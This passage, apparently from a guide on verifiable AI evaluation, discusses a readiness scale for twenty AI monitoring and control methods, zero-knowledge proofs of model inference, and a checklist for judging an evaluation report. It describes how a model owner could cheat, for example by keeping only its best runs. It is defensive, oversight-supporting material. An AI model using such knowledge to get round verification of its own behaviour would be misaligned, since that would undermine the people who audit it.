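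Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, offers a scale for judging how ready such methods are. It covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use:

- Level 1: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production.
- Level 2: the technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, which should take two to three years.
- Level 3: key components are missing, and research should take five to ten years.
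- Level 4: the method is only an academic idea.

Ansari published the scale in September 2026, two months before FlashProve appeared. By its definitions, proofs of plaintext inference now fit level 2. FlashProve works on a very large model, but it is still a research prototype for short requests. Proofs of encrypted inference fit level 3 until someone adds CKKS bootstrapping and hidden weights.

The estimate of five to ten years for level 3 may be too pessimistic, because the time to prove one ciphertext multiplication fell from more than seven minutes in 2023 to about two seconds in 2026.

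Ansari assesses a method's readiness separately from how well it withstands cheating. Fifteen of the twenty methods are at level 1, but only if the company running the model cooperates and the users have limited skills and resources. None of the twenty is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. In a model test, the company running the model is the party most likely to cheat, so an evaluator should ask who a method was designed to stop.

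### Judging a finished evaluation

A regulator or customer who receives only the final report can check the following:

- The owner published the commitment before receiving any questions, and the same commitment appears in every proof. An independent timestamp is better evidence than a date in the owner's own records.
- The function is public, including the architecture, the polynomials, the FHE parameters and the rules for converting the weights. A third party should be able to rebuild the verifier from this description and get the same verification key. The owner has also disclosed any fixed instructions or included them in the commitment.
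- If the proof system needs a secret set-up, the report names the contributors, and at least one of them is independent of the owner.
- Someone other than the owner has looked for missing constraints in the exact version of the circuit that the owner used. A review of an earlier version isn't enough, because a later optimisation may have removed a necessary check.
- The report gives the soundness level and the assumptions behind it. At 100 bits, an owner who tries 2^60 false proofs has about a one in a trillion chance of success. If the evaluator checked only a sample, the report should also give the probability of missing a realistic amount of cheating.
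- Both sides signed a record at the start of every session, including those that failed or that somebody stopped. Otherwise, the owner could abandon bad runs and keep the best. For a model that gets 60% of 1,000 questions right on average, the best of five runs with fresh questions would be about 1.8 percentage points too high. The log should also show that each new attempt used new questions and keys.
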